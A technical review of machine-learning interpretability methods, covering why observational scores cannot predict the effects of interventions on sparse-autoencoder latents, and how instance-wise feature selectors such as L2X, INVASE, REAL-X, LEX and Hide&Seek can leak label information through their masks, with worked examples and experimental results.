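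Researchers often find latents by observation and then use them to change a model's behaviour. They may steer the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations, or ablate the latent by setting it to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observational evidence can't, in general, predict the effects of these interventions.

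Take an activation with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal on every prompt. The later layers compute an output $F$ from them, and for any number $t$ that output could be

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The bracket is zero on every prompt, so the data are the same for every $t$. But an intervention that raises $x_1$ by 1 and leaves $x_2$ alone changes the output by $t$. The effect could be zero, large and positive, or large and negative, and no score computed from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish these cases.

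The general result concerns the first-order effect of an intervention. Let $H$ be the activation on a prompt and $\Delta(H)$ the change that the intervention makes to it. Averaged over prompts, the first-order effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. Guo and colleagues add to $F$ a linear function that is zero on all the observed activations. It leaves every observed output unchanged, but it can shift $\alpha$ by any amount, as long as the average change $\Delta$ points at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations differ. The result also requires that these altered functions count as possible descriptions of the later layers.

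The paper's data easily meet this condition. The paper compares prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group in the evaluation data has more than eleven prompts. Eleven activations can differ from one another in at most ten independent directions, out of thousands. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering change lay outside those directions.

Guo and colleagues' experiments use correlations, rank tests, differences between class means, linear probes and a feature-importance method called FDFI, but not knockoffs. The theorem still covers knockoffs because it applies to any score computed from activations and outcomes. The analyst generates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome, and the altered function doesn't change the activations or outcomes, so every $W$ stays the same. A knockoff analysis can bound the share of null latents on a list,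 but it can't determine how the output would respond to a change in any latent on that list.

Two of the theorem's conditions fit the sentiment study poorly. The theorem takes the outcome from the model's output, whereas Enkhbayar used human labels, and the activations of a small model may vary in every possible direction across 4,096 sentences. The conclusion still holds for human labels because the analysis doesn't use any layer after layer 3. Replacing all those later layers with random weights would not change which 129 latents were selected. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents are only statistically associated with sentiment and proposes combining knockoffs with interventions.

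### Gradients compared with probes

A researcher with access to the network's weights can measure the effect of an intervention directly or estimate it from gradients with one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top-ranked latent changed the activations about four times as much. The gradient estimates were close to both measured effects.

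They picked this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better, so it shows only that such reversals occur. The wider evidence comes from 11 tasks on four models. In one experiment, they ablated single latents that FDFI had selected and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a probe (here, a linear regression of the output on a latent's score at the final token). The errors below are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

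| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes did worse than chance because a prediction of no change counts as a miss. A probe that uses only the final token makes this prediction whenever the latent is inactive there, even if the latent is active earlier in the prompt. Averaging a latent's score over all tokens largely fixed this problem, but the averaged probes still differed in sign from the gradient-based effect for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

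Probes also overstated the effect of steering. The largest probe coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the effect that Guo and colleagues measured when they steered those latents by a small amount. The gradient had the correct sign in all 380 cases and was nearly exact in size, but it became unreliable for large changes. When they added five times a latent's maximum activation, the effect differed from the gradient prediction by more than half of that prediction for 65% to 74% of the latents selected by FDFI.

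Even an ordinary ablation can be too large a change for a gradient to estimate its effect accurately. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is a quarter of its square, so 0 or 1. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The gradient predicts an average fall of 1, because it extends the steep slope at 2 down to zero. A linear probe gives exactly 0.5 here because zero is one of the observed activation values.

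Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing up to ten latents to ablate together. They used gradients on one set of prompts to find the group with the largest predicted effect, then ablated it on other prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating this group had a larger effect than ablating groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

The advantage of the gradient-based groups over FDFI was less certain. They had a larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the interval for the average difference included zero. FDFI is the closest of the tested methods to knockoffs, since it accounts for correlations between latents and applies a standard procedure for bounding the FDR. Observational selection with error control may therefore find influential latents reasonably often, but the researcher still has to intervene on each latent, or compute its gradient,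 to learn what changing it would do.

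## Selectors that pass the answer through the mask: L2X, INVASE and REAL-X

A knockoff analysis returns one list of features for a whole data set. A bank that has to justify refusing an applicant needs the features that mattered for that applicant, which may differ from those that mattered for others. A selector can provide a list for each input, because it reads the full input and chooses which features the predictor will see. Once the selector and predictor networks are trained, each explanation takes one pass through the selector, whereas methods such as SHAP run the model many times per input.

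L2X, the method of *Learning to Explain* (2018), trains the two networks together. So does INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, the team behind KnockoffGAN, introduced in the same year. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective as

$$\max_{\text{sel},\,\text{pred}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

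Here $s$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $m(x, s)$ is the input with every dropped feature replaced by a fixed value. The penalty $R$ grows with the number of features kept, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. L2X instead fixes the number of features kept. The outcome $y$ can be the true label or the output of an existing model. If $y$ is a model's output, the predictor stands in for that model, and the mask explains the model only to the extent that the two agree.

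### Gradients through a random mask

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X (proposed by Jethani and colleagues) draw the mask at random with probabilities set by the selector. The average loss changes smoothly with those probabilities, so the selector can learn by gradient descent. If the selector instead kept every feature that scored above 0.5, raising a score from 0.61 to 0.62 would leave the mask and the loss unchanged, so the gradient would be zero. Computing the average loss exactly for $d$ features would take $2^d$ masks, so each method estimates the gradient from a few draws.

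L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax, also called the Concrete distribution. It adds a random number $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each feature's probability $p_j$ and turns the sums into weights:

$$c_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Feature $j$ gets the largest weight with probability exactly $p_j$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ moves the largest weight closer to 1 and the others closer to 0. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and Gumbel draws of 0.1, 1.2 and −0.4, the weights are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1, and 0.003, 0.997 and 0.000 at 0.1. To keep up to $k$ features, L2X draws $k$ such sets of weights and multiplies each feature by its largest weight across the sets.

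Because the weights vary smoothly, the gradient can pass from the predictor through the mask into the selector. This gradient has low variance but is biased, because it is computed for a soft mask instead of the binary mask required for an explanation. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance.

INVASE tosses a coin for each feature and gives the predictor a hard mask, which, as *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) notes, blocks backpropagation from the predictor to the selector. INVASE relies on the score-function identity instead:

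$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[h(s)] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(s)\, \nabla \log q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)\big]$$

where $h(s)$ is the log-likelihood that the predictor achieves with mask $s$. (The penalty is easy to handle separately.) Training makes a mask more likely if it did well. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Suppose the selector keeps a feature with probability 0.5, and the log-likelihood is −0.5 with the feature and −0.7 without it. The gradient with respect to the feature's log-odds is 0.05, but a single draw gives either −0.25 or 0.35.

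To reduce this noise, INVASE subtracts the log-likelihood of a third network, the baseline, which receives all the features. If the baseline's log-likelihood is −0.4, the two possible estimates become −0.05 and 0.15. Their average is still 0.05, but their spread falls to a third of its previous size. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes this setup in reinforcement learning terms, with the selector as an actor and the predictor as a critic. With hundreds of features, noise is still a problem because the coin tosses for all the other features also affect $h(s)$.

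REAL-X also draws hard masks but uses an estimator called REBAR, which needs two soft masks as well. One, $z$, becomes the hard mask $s$ when rounded. The other, $\tilde{z}$, is a fresh draw from the soft masks that round to the same $s$. The estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \big[h(s) - h(\tilde{z})\big]\,\nabla \log q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x) + \nabla h(z) - \nabla h(\tilde{z})$$

A soft mask at a low temperature scores nearly the same as the corresponding hard mask, so the difference in brackets is small and most of the noise cancels. The last two terms add back, on average, what the subtraction removed, so the estimate stays unbiased.

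| | L2X | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask during training | Soft | Hard | Hard |
| Bias of the gradient | Some, less at low temperature | None | None |
| Variance | Low | High | Usually lower than INVASE |
| Networks to train | Two | Three | Two |
| Predictor passes per selector update | One | One | Three |

The sampling noise helps the optimiser find the mask that scores best on the objective, but it doesn't stop information leakage. If that mask leaks, a better gradient estimator finds it sooner. The noise also fades as training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

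### Reading the label from the position

Suppose each row has four features, all fair coin tosses, and the label is 1 when features 3 and 4 differ. Features 1 and 2 are noise. A selector can compute the label from features 3 and 4, then keep only feature 1 when the label is 1 and only feature 2 when it is 0. A predictor trained with this selector soon learns to predict the label without error from which feature was kept, even though that feature's value carries no information about the label.

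A predictor trained on random masks can't do this, because those masks don't depend on the row. Half the rows in which it receives only feature 1 have the label 1, so its best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693.

| Selector keeps | Loss, predictor trained jointly | Loss, predictor trained on random masks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 if the label is 1, feature 2 if it is 0 | 0 | 0.693 | $\lambda$ |
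| Features 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | $2\lambda$ |
| Nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Under joint training, the leaking selector has a lower penalized loss than the non-leaking one for any positive penalty $\lambda$ per selected feature, because it achieves the same prediction loss with one feature fewer. (Keeping feature 1 for one label and nothing for the other would reduce the penalty further.) With the predictor trained on random masks, the non-leaking selector has the lower penalized loss when $\lambda$ is below 0.347.

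Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical example. A selector reads all of a patient's test results. If they point to pneumonia, it keeps only the patient's height, and if they point to a cold, it keeps only the hair colour. A diagnosis made from the kept feature is as accurate as the test results allow, but the explanation wrongly suggests that height is evidence of pneumonia.

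In the toy case, the loss is zero even on new rows, because the rule that links position to label holds for every row the selector will process. This differs from overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training rows, so its loss is higher on new rows and more data reduces the gap. Here, even unlimited data would only help the optimiser learn the rule more reliably. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem, because the two networks together are a good classifier, with the selector determining the label and the predictor reading it from the mask.

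The mask can also reveal the values of the features it drops. In an example from *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024), the label is the sum of two coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The selector keeps the first toss if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0. It keeps only 0.75 features per row on average, yet each of the four possible combinations of mask and kept value identifies both tosses, and therefore the label.

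### Where joint training favours a leak

Jethani and colleagues prove that the joint objective favours leakage in two situations. One is when the features completely determine the label and there are no more classes than features. The best solution then keeps at most one feature per row, whatever the features mean, because the choice of feature can encode the label. For example, a mask that keeps at most one of the 784 pixels in a digit image has 785 possible patterns, and ten are enough to identify the digit. Keeping more pixels would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

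If the label is partly random, the selector can use different patterns for different probabilities. With 785 patterns, it could encode the probability of a binary outcome to within a tenth of a percentage point. Selecting two pixels would allow more than 300,000 patterns.

The other situation involves a branching feature, one that only determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of estimating the risk of death in patients with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the estimate should use images of the heart. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to keep, then drop the level itself. The predictor infers the branch from the type of image it receives.

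The proof compares this selector with one that also keeps the branching feature. Both allow the best possible predictions, but the selector that leaves out the branching feature has a lower penalty. A doctor who reads the explanations would never learn that troponin mattered, although it affected every prediction.

### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code. It trains the predictor on masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, regardless of the row. The selector must then find masks that work with this predictor. At the optimum, the predictor's output for any mask is the true distribution of the label given the kept values alone. Jethani and colleagues also train a separate network, EVAL-X, in the same way to test other methods' selections.

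They compared L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and BASE-X, a control that uses the same gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. On handwritten digits, they chose for each method the smallest selections whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the 97.8% reached by a network that saw every pixel.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
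| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X reached 96% accuracy with a single pixel per image. Under EVAL-X, accuracy with that pixel was about the same as always guessing the most common digit. The BASE-X results show that REAL-X's advantage doesn't come from its gradient estimator. BASE-X's masks visibly encoded the digit, with few or no pixels selected for 1s and 7s.

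The pattern was similar for chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X had accuracies of at least 73% with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% under EVAL-X, where guessing gives about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

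In simulations with ten ordinary features and a branching one, REAL-X kept the branching feature in every row. The joint methods, which in theory should never keep it, did so in 24% to 62% of rows. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and to the fixed number of features L2X selects, which can leave a spare place for the branching feature. REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 10.7% of its selections compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

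EVAL-X is trained the same way as REAL-X's predictor, so the comparison could favour REAL-X. For the simulated data, Jethani and colleagues checked this by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of the eleven features. REAL-X still came first on all three data sets, though its lead on one was tiny, with a 0.876 chance of ranking a random positive row above a random negative one, against 0.870 for the next best methods.

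No such check is possible for images, which points to a drawback of the remedy. The predictor has to do well on every subset of pixels, and 784 pixels have about $10^{236}$ subsets. Random masks also rarely resemble useful ones. If each pixel has an even chance of being kept, a mask keeps 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor almost never trains on a mask that keeps fewer than 300. It therefore has to extrapolate when an explanation keeps only 30 pixels, and the selector may choose pixels that exploit the resulting errors.

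### LEX and the choice of replacement value

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, trace part of this difficulty to the replacement value. Their method, LEX, treats the mask as a hidden variable in a probability model. The probability of a label is an average over masks $Z$ from the selector and over completed inputs $\tilde{X}$, in which replacement values fill the gaps:

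$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{X}}\; p_{\text{pred}}(y \mid \tilde{X})$$

The analyst fits both networks by maximum likelihood, with a penalty or a limit on the number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all follow this form, though they optimise it differently, and all three replace unselected features with zeros. LEX instead replaces them with several draws from an estimated conditional distribution and averages the predictions.

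If masked features are replaced with a constant, the predictor has to learn a different function for each mask, and the best such predictor has abrupt jumps that neural networks approximate badly. If they are replaced with random draws, the predictor receives complete rows that look like real ones. Jethani and colleagues recommended a constant outside the features' range, so that the predictor can't mistake a masked feature for a real value. Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9 on simulated data with standard normal features, and both selection and accuracy became much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1.

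Another experiment used images with a digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order, labeled by the digit. A selector that keeps pixels from the clothing is either wasting them or passing information through the mask. When each method kept about 10% of the pixels, LEX selected fewer clothing pixels than joint training with zeros or the REAL-X approach did. In detecting smiles in photographs of faces, using random draws to fill in the masked pixels did no better than using a constant.

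LEX trains the selector and predictor jointly, so it depends on the random draws to hide the mask. It also needs a model that generates the missing values, plus several draws of masks and values at each training step.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues use the word "encoding" for leakage about the label and define it for any explanation that selects features, however someone produced it. Let $e(x)$ be the mask for input $x$, and $x_v$ the values of the features that mask $v$ keeps. The explanation encodes if, for masks and values that occur with positive probability,

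$$P\big(y \mid x_v = a,\; e(x) = v\big) \neq P\big(y \mid x_v = a\big)$$

This means that someone who knows the kept values would change their prediction on learning that the selector chose exactly those features. If the two sides are always equal, all of the explanation's predictive information is in the kept values.

The definition reveals a leak that random masks don't prevent. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector that may keep only one feature does best by keeping $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. Given only that $a$ is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7. Knowing that the selector chose $a$ also reveals that $c$ is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

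A predictor trained on random masks gives its prediction a probability of 70%, so it isn't using information encoded in the mask. But its prediction is right on 90% of these rows because the selector used $c$ to pick the relevant toss, and this raises the selector's score. Keeping $c$ as well would improve the average log-likelihood by 0.116, from −0.441 to −0.325. If the penalty per feature is between 0.116 and 0.252, REAL-X therefore scores best by leaving out $c$, the branching feature. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a similar simulation, at least 80% of its selections matched the leaking pattern. All of its selections did so on composite images of cats and dogs, where a patch of colour determined which animal gave the label.

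EVAL-X misses the problem as well. Puli and colleagues prove that its highest possible score always goes to a non-encoding explanation, but a limit on the number of features can put that score out of reach. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the mutual information between the label and the event that the selector chose this mask, given the kept values. For the three coin tosses, with their setting of $\alpha = 20$, the scores are:

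| Selector keeps | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ it points to | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always $a$ | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| $a$ if $c$ is 1, $b$ if $c$ is 0 | −0.441 | 2.035 | −2.476 |

The theorem behind STRIPE-X guarantees that some $\alpha$ is large enough to rank a given encoding explanation below a given non-encoding one, but that value may be much larger than 20 if the leak is faint. A larger $\alpha$ also magnifies errors in the estimated penalty.

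The measure can also be applied to explanations that don't come from a selector network. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge invented film reviews and mark every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and a second sentence sometimes contained an instruction to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, the model marked the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation reaches in this task.

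Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter standard that also rules out leaks about the dropped features. They prove that a selector meets it if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values the mask keeps. REAL-X's selector reads the whole input, so it isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. Their own method, SUWR, uncovers features in steps, bases each choice only on what it has already uncovered, and can't undo a choice. With the three tosses, it would have to uncover $c$ before it could choose which of the others to keep, so $c$ would appear in the explanation.

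### Explanations for a chosen class

Leakage can also occur without a selector trained with a predictor. Many common methods, including SHAP and LIME, explain one class at a time and score each feature by how much it supports that class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that if the explained class is the true label, the top features can predict the label better than all the features.

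For example, suppose two features each agree with a balanced binary label 80% of the time, independently of each other given the label. When the features disagree, the correct probability of either class is 50%. An explanation for the true class keeps the feature that supports that class and drops the other, so the predicted probability of the true class rises to 80%. The average loss over all rows is 0.279 with the one feature selected this way, 0.374 with both features, and 0.500 with one feature chosen without looking at the label. The predictor here is the exact conditional distribution, so better training wouldn't help.

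Using the predicted class instead of the true one removes this advantage on average, because the explanation then depends only on the input. In some rows, the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". If an explanation drops the word "denies", a 55% chance of readmission may look like 80%.

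Seven class-dependent methods were tested on heart traces, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When the true label was the chosen class, many of them selected feature subsets that scored higher than the full input on all three data sets. Some of this gain could be estimation error, since the evaluating network may handle small subsets better. But the gain was much smaller for two methods that can't leak on average because they are designed to preserve the whole distribution over classes.

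For the predicted class, neither kind of method was consistently better. REAL-X, which doesn't depend on a chosen class, had the highest score of ten methods on the heart traces, but its lead was well within the uncertainty. It had the second lowest score on the retinal photographs. On the hospital notes it failed to train at any of the five penalty strengths tried, which the paper attributes to its score-function gradients needing more tuning.

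## Filling unselected features with random draws: Hide&Seek

REAL-X stops the predictor from reading the mask by training it separately on random masks, but the predictor then has to learn far more feature subsets than the selector will ever use. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps keep joint training but replace each dropped feature with a random draw from its own column. Because the replacement is a plausible value, the predictor has a harder time telling that anything is missing.

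The selector, called Hide, reads a row $x$ and returns a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1 for every feature. Each feature is then mixed with a random draw:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\, x'_j$$

Here $x'_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in a randomly chosen training row, with a separate choice for each feature. The predictor, called Seek, receives only $z$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p(y \mid z) + \frac{\lambda}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j\Big]$$

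where $d$ is the number of features. A feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

A small change in $m_j$ produces a small change in $z_j$, so the gradient passes directly from the predictor to the selector. Hide&Seek therefore needs none of the gradient estimators that INVASE and REAL-X use. However, the list of selected features only roughly describes the predictor's input. For example, a feature with a mask value of 0.45 is not on the list, although its value made up 45% of the mix.

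### What a fractional mask keeps

When the replacement values are zeros, a fractional mask scales a feature down without hiding its value. At a mask value of 0.1, a feature value of 3.0 reaches the predictor as 0.3, and the predictor can multiply by ten to recover it. The selector can therefore scale down every feature to lower the penalty, while the predictor enlarges its weights to compensate.

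Noise prevents this, because multiplying $z_j$ by ten enlarges the noise as well. If the feature and the draw are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, and the mask is fixed, the mixed value carries this much information about the feature:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{(1-m)^2}\right)$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats, so a half-open mask passes exactly half a bit.

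| Mask value | Kept with zeros | Kept with Gaussian draws (nats) | Variance of the mixed feature, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Everything | 0.006 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | Everything | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | Everything | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | Everything | Everything | 1 |

The formula doesn't hold for columns with only a few distinct values. In a column of zeros and ones with a mask value of 0.1, the mixed value is 0 or 0.9 when the real value is 0, and 0.1 or 1 when the real value is 1. A predictor that learns this mapping recovers the feature completely at a tenth of the full penalty. For such a column, a mask value of 0.5 hides more than one of 0.1, because a mixed value of 0.5 can come from a real value of either 0 or 1.

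The variances in the table show another weakness. For a fixed mask and an independent draw, the mixed feature has $m^2 + (1-m)^2$ times the original variance, so the spread of its values carries information about the mask. A single Gaussian feature reveals little, since a predictor trying to distinguish a half-open mask from a closed one would be right about 58% of the time. With 100 features, all half-open for one label and all closed for the other, it would be right about 99% of the time, even if none of the features were related to the label.

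If the two labels are equally common, that code incurs the same penalty as keeping 25 of the 100 features fully open in every row, so it is worthwhile only when the label depends on many features. Multiplying the draw by $\sqrt{1-m^2}$ instead of $1-m$, much as DiffKnock's diffusion model does, would keep the variance of a standardised feature constant and remove this clue.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, had already used the same mix on the activations of trained image networks, with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. They warn that the mixed activations generally don't keep the original variance, because the mask depends on the input. The table shows that the variance shrinks even when the mask doesn't depend on the input. They estimate the information that passes by treating the mixed activation as if its variance had not changed, which gives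 an upper bound. For a half-open mask on a Gaussian activation, the bound is 0.44 nats, while the exact value is 0.35.

### Switch features

Ellinson and colleagues test for leakage with switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. Their example is a café whose daily profit depends on whether the temperature is below 20°C. If it is, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. Otherwise, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea.

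A selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and a predictor trained with that selector learns that zero means "warm". The predictions stay just as accurate, and the selector is penalized for one fewer feature on each warm day.

The proof of the general result follows the same steps. The result covers more cases than the two theorems of Jethani and colleagues, since the outcome can be a number or have any number of classes, and the branches can share features. A corollary shows that a leaking pair can reach an error rate equal to the probability of the switch feature's most common range without losing any accuracy. If 70% of days are cold, the pair can leave out the temperature on those days and so mark it as unimportant 70% of the time.

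Ellinson and colleagues point out that this result only shows that such a code exists. Training may never find it, and other codes may omit the feature more often. In the café example, a selector that keeps hot chocolate sales on cold days and iced tea sales on warm days reveals the branch by that choice, so it could leave out the temperature every day.

Filling dropped features with random draws makes the trick increase the loss. In their simpler example, a café sells ice cream only on days of 25°C or above. Suppose that half of all days are that warm, and that the selector again drops the temperature on warm days. With zeros, the loss is still 0. With random draws, half of the warm days get a cold value, so when the predictor receives a cold value, the day was warm one time in three. The average loss is then 0.48, compared with 0.69 if the selector never keeps the temperature. Whatever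 the penalty, the selector does better by either keeping the temperature every day or dropping it every day.

### What the argument against leakage covers

If a selector always kept the same features and filled in the rest with draws from their distribution given the kept ones, the mixed rows would have exactly the same distribution as real rows. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that leakage is impossible with binary masks and conditional draws. But a selector chooses the features after reading the row, and the argument doesn't cover that case.

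A simple counterexample uses a row of 18 independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The label is 1 if the first ten contain an odd number of ones, so the last eight are irrelevant. The selector computes the label, drops the first ten features, and keeps each of the last eight only if its value equals the label. Otherwise, a fresh toss replaces that value and matches the label half the time. Each of the eight values that reach the predictor therefore matches the label with probability 3/4, and a majority vote over them is right about 93% of the time, even though the explanation lists only irrelevant features.

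| Selector | Average number of features kept | Prediction loss | Total loss at a penalty of 0.05 per kept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ten relevant features | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Keeps irrelevant features that match the label | 4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Keeps nothing | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The masks here are binary, and because the tosses are independent, drawing from the conditional distribution is the same as drawing from the marginal. So even in the ideal construction, joint training can favour a leak, because the draws hide which features the selector kept, but the selector can still choose which *values* the predictor sees.

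Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem for knockoffs, noting that the swap property holds for a set of features fixed in advance but not for one that depends on the row. The same objection applies to conditional draws. The method they use also departs from the ideal by using fractional masks and marginal draws, so the case that it doesn't leak in practice rests on experiments.

### A penalty that rises slowly

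The mask and the predictor depend on each other during training. If the penalty closes a feature's mask before the predictor has learned to use that feature, the predictor receives only noise in its place. It then has nothing to learn from, and opening the mask brings no immediate gain. To avoid this, Ellinson and colleagues raise the penalty with the square of the training time:

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

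With 500 epochs (passes through the data) and a maximum of 0.3, the penalty weight is 0.012 after 100 epochs and 0.075 after 250.

The shape of the penalty's rise strongly affects feature selection. Averaged over the six synthetic tasks below, the quadratic schedule had a power of 97.7% and an FDR of 2.5%. A linear rise reduced the power to 78.4%, and a square-root rise, which reaches high penalties soonest, reduced it to 38.3%. Exponents above 2 kept the power near 99% but selected more irrelevant features, with an FDR of 6.7% for an exponent of 5.

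In the comparisons, INVASE and REAL-X used a constant penalty and much larger networks, with about 100,000 and 57,000 parameters against 3,000 for Hide&Seek. Any difference in the results can therefore come from the penalty schedule or the network size as well as from the random draws.

### Six synthetic tasks

The main experiment uses 10,000 training rows of 11 independent standard normal features. The label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^U)$. In the first three tasks, $U$ is the same function for every row:

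- Syn1: the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$
- Syn2: the squares of the four features from $X_3$ to $X_6$, added together, minus 4
- Syn3: $|X_8| + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}} - 10\sin(0.2X_7) - 2.4$

In the other three, $X_{11}$ determines which of two functions applies. Syn4 uses the first function when $X_{11}$ is negative and the second otherwise. Syn5 switches between the first and third in the same way, and Syn6 between the second and third. Each cell below gives the power, then the FDR, in per cent. Each figure is the median over 20 runs of the average across test rows.

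| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 |

L2X must select the same number of features in every row, which was five in the last three tasks. When only three are relevant, two of its selections must be wrong. It also needed more data than the other methods. In a single run with a million training rows, it found every relevant feature in the first two tasks and at least 83% in the rest.

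In the three switch tasks, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median switch accuracy of 100%, meaning that they selected the switch feature, $X_{11}$, in every row. INVASE selected it in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%. Hide&Seek's FDR was zero in the first three tasks, where $X_{11}$ is irrelevant, so it doesn't simply select that feature everywhere.

INVASE lost power on these tasks entirely because it often omitted the switch, $X_{11}$. When Ellinson and colleagues added $X_{11}$ to its selections wherever it was missing, its power rose to at least 99.8% in all three. Since $X_{11}$ is negative half the time, the corollary gives an achievable error rate of 50%, very close to INVASE's. But the two branches of each task use different features, so a perfect code could have dropped the switch in every row, and INVASE seems to have found a good code but not the best one.

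The kind of leak in the coin-toss example would also have brought little benefit in these tasks. The final penalty was about 0.027 per fully open feature, so keeping all five relevant features added a penalty of only 0.14. Replacing them with a code built from irrelevant features could not have reduced the penalty by more than that.

Training and explaining took 5 seconds with Hide&Seek, 3 seconds with L2X, 76 seconds with REAL-X and nearly 79 minutes with INVASE. INVASE ran for 10,000 epochs and Hide&Seek for 500, so the times depend on the chosen settings as well as the computation needed for each gradient estimate.

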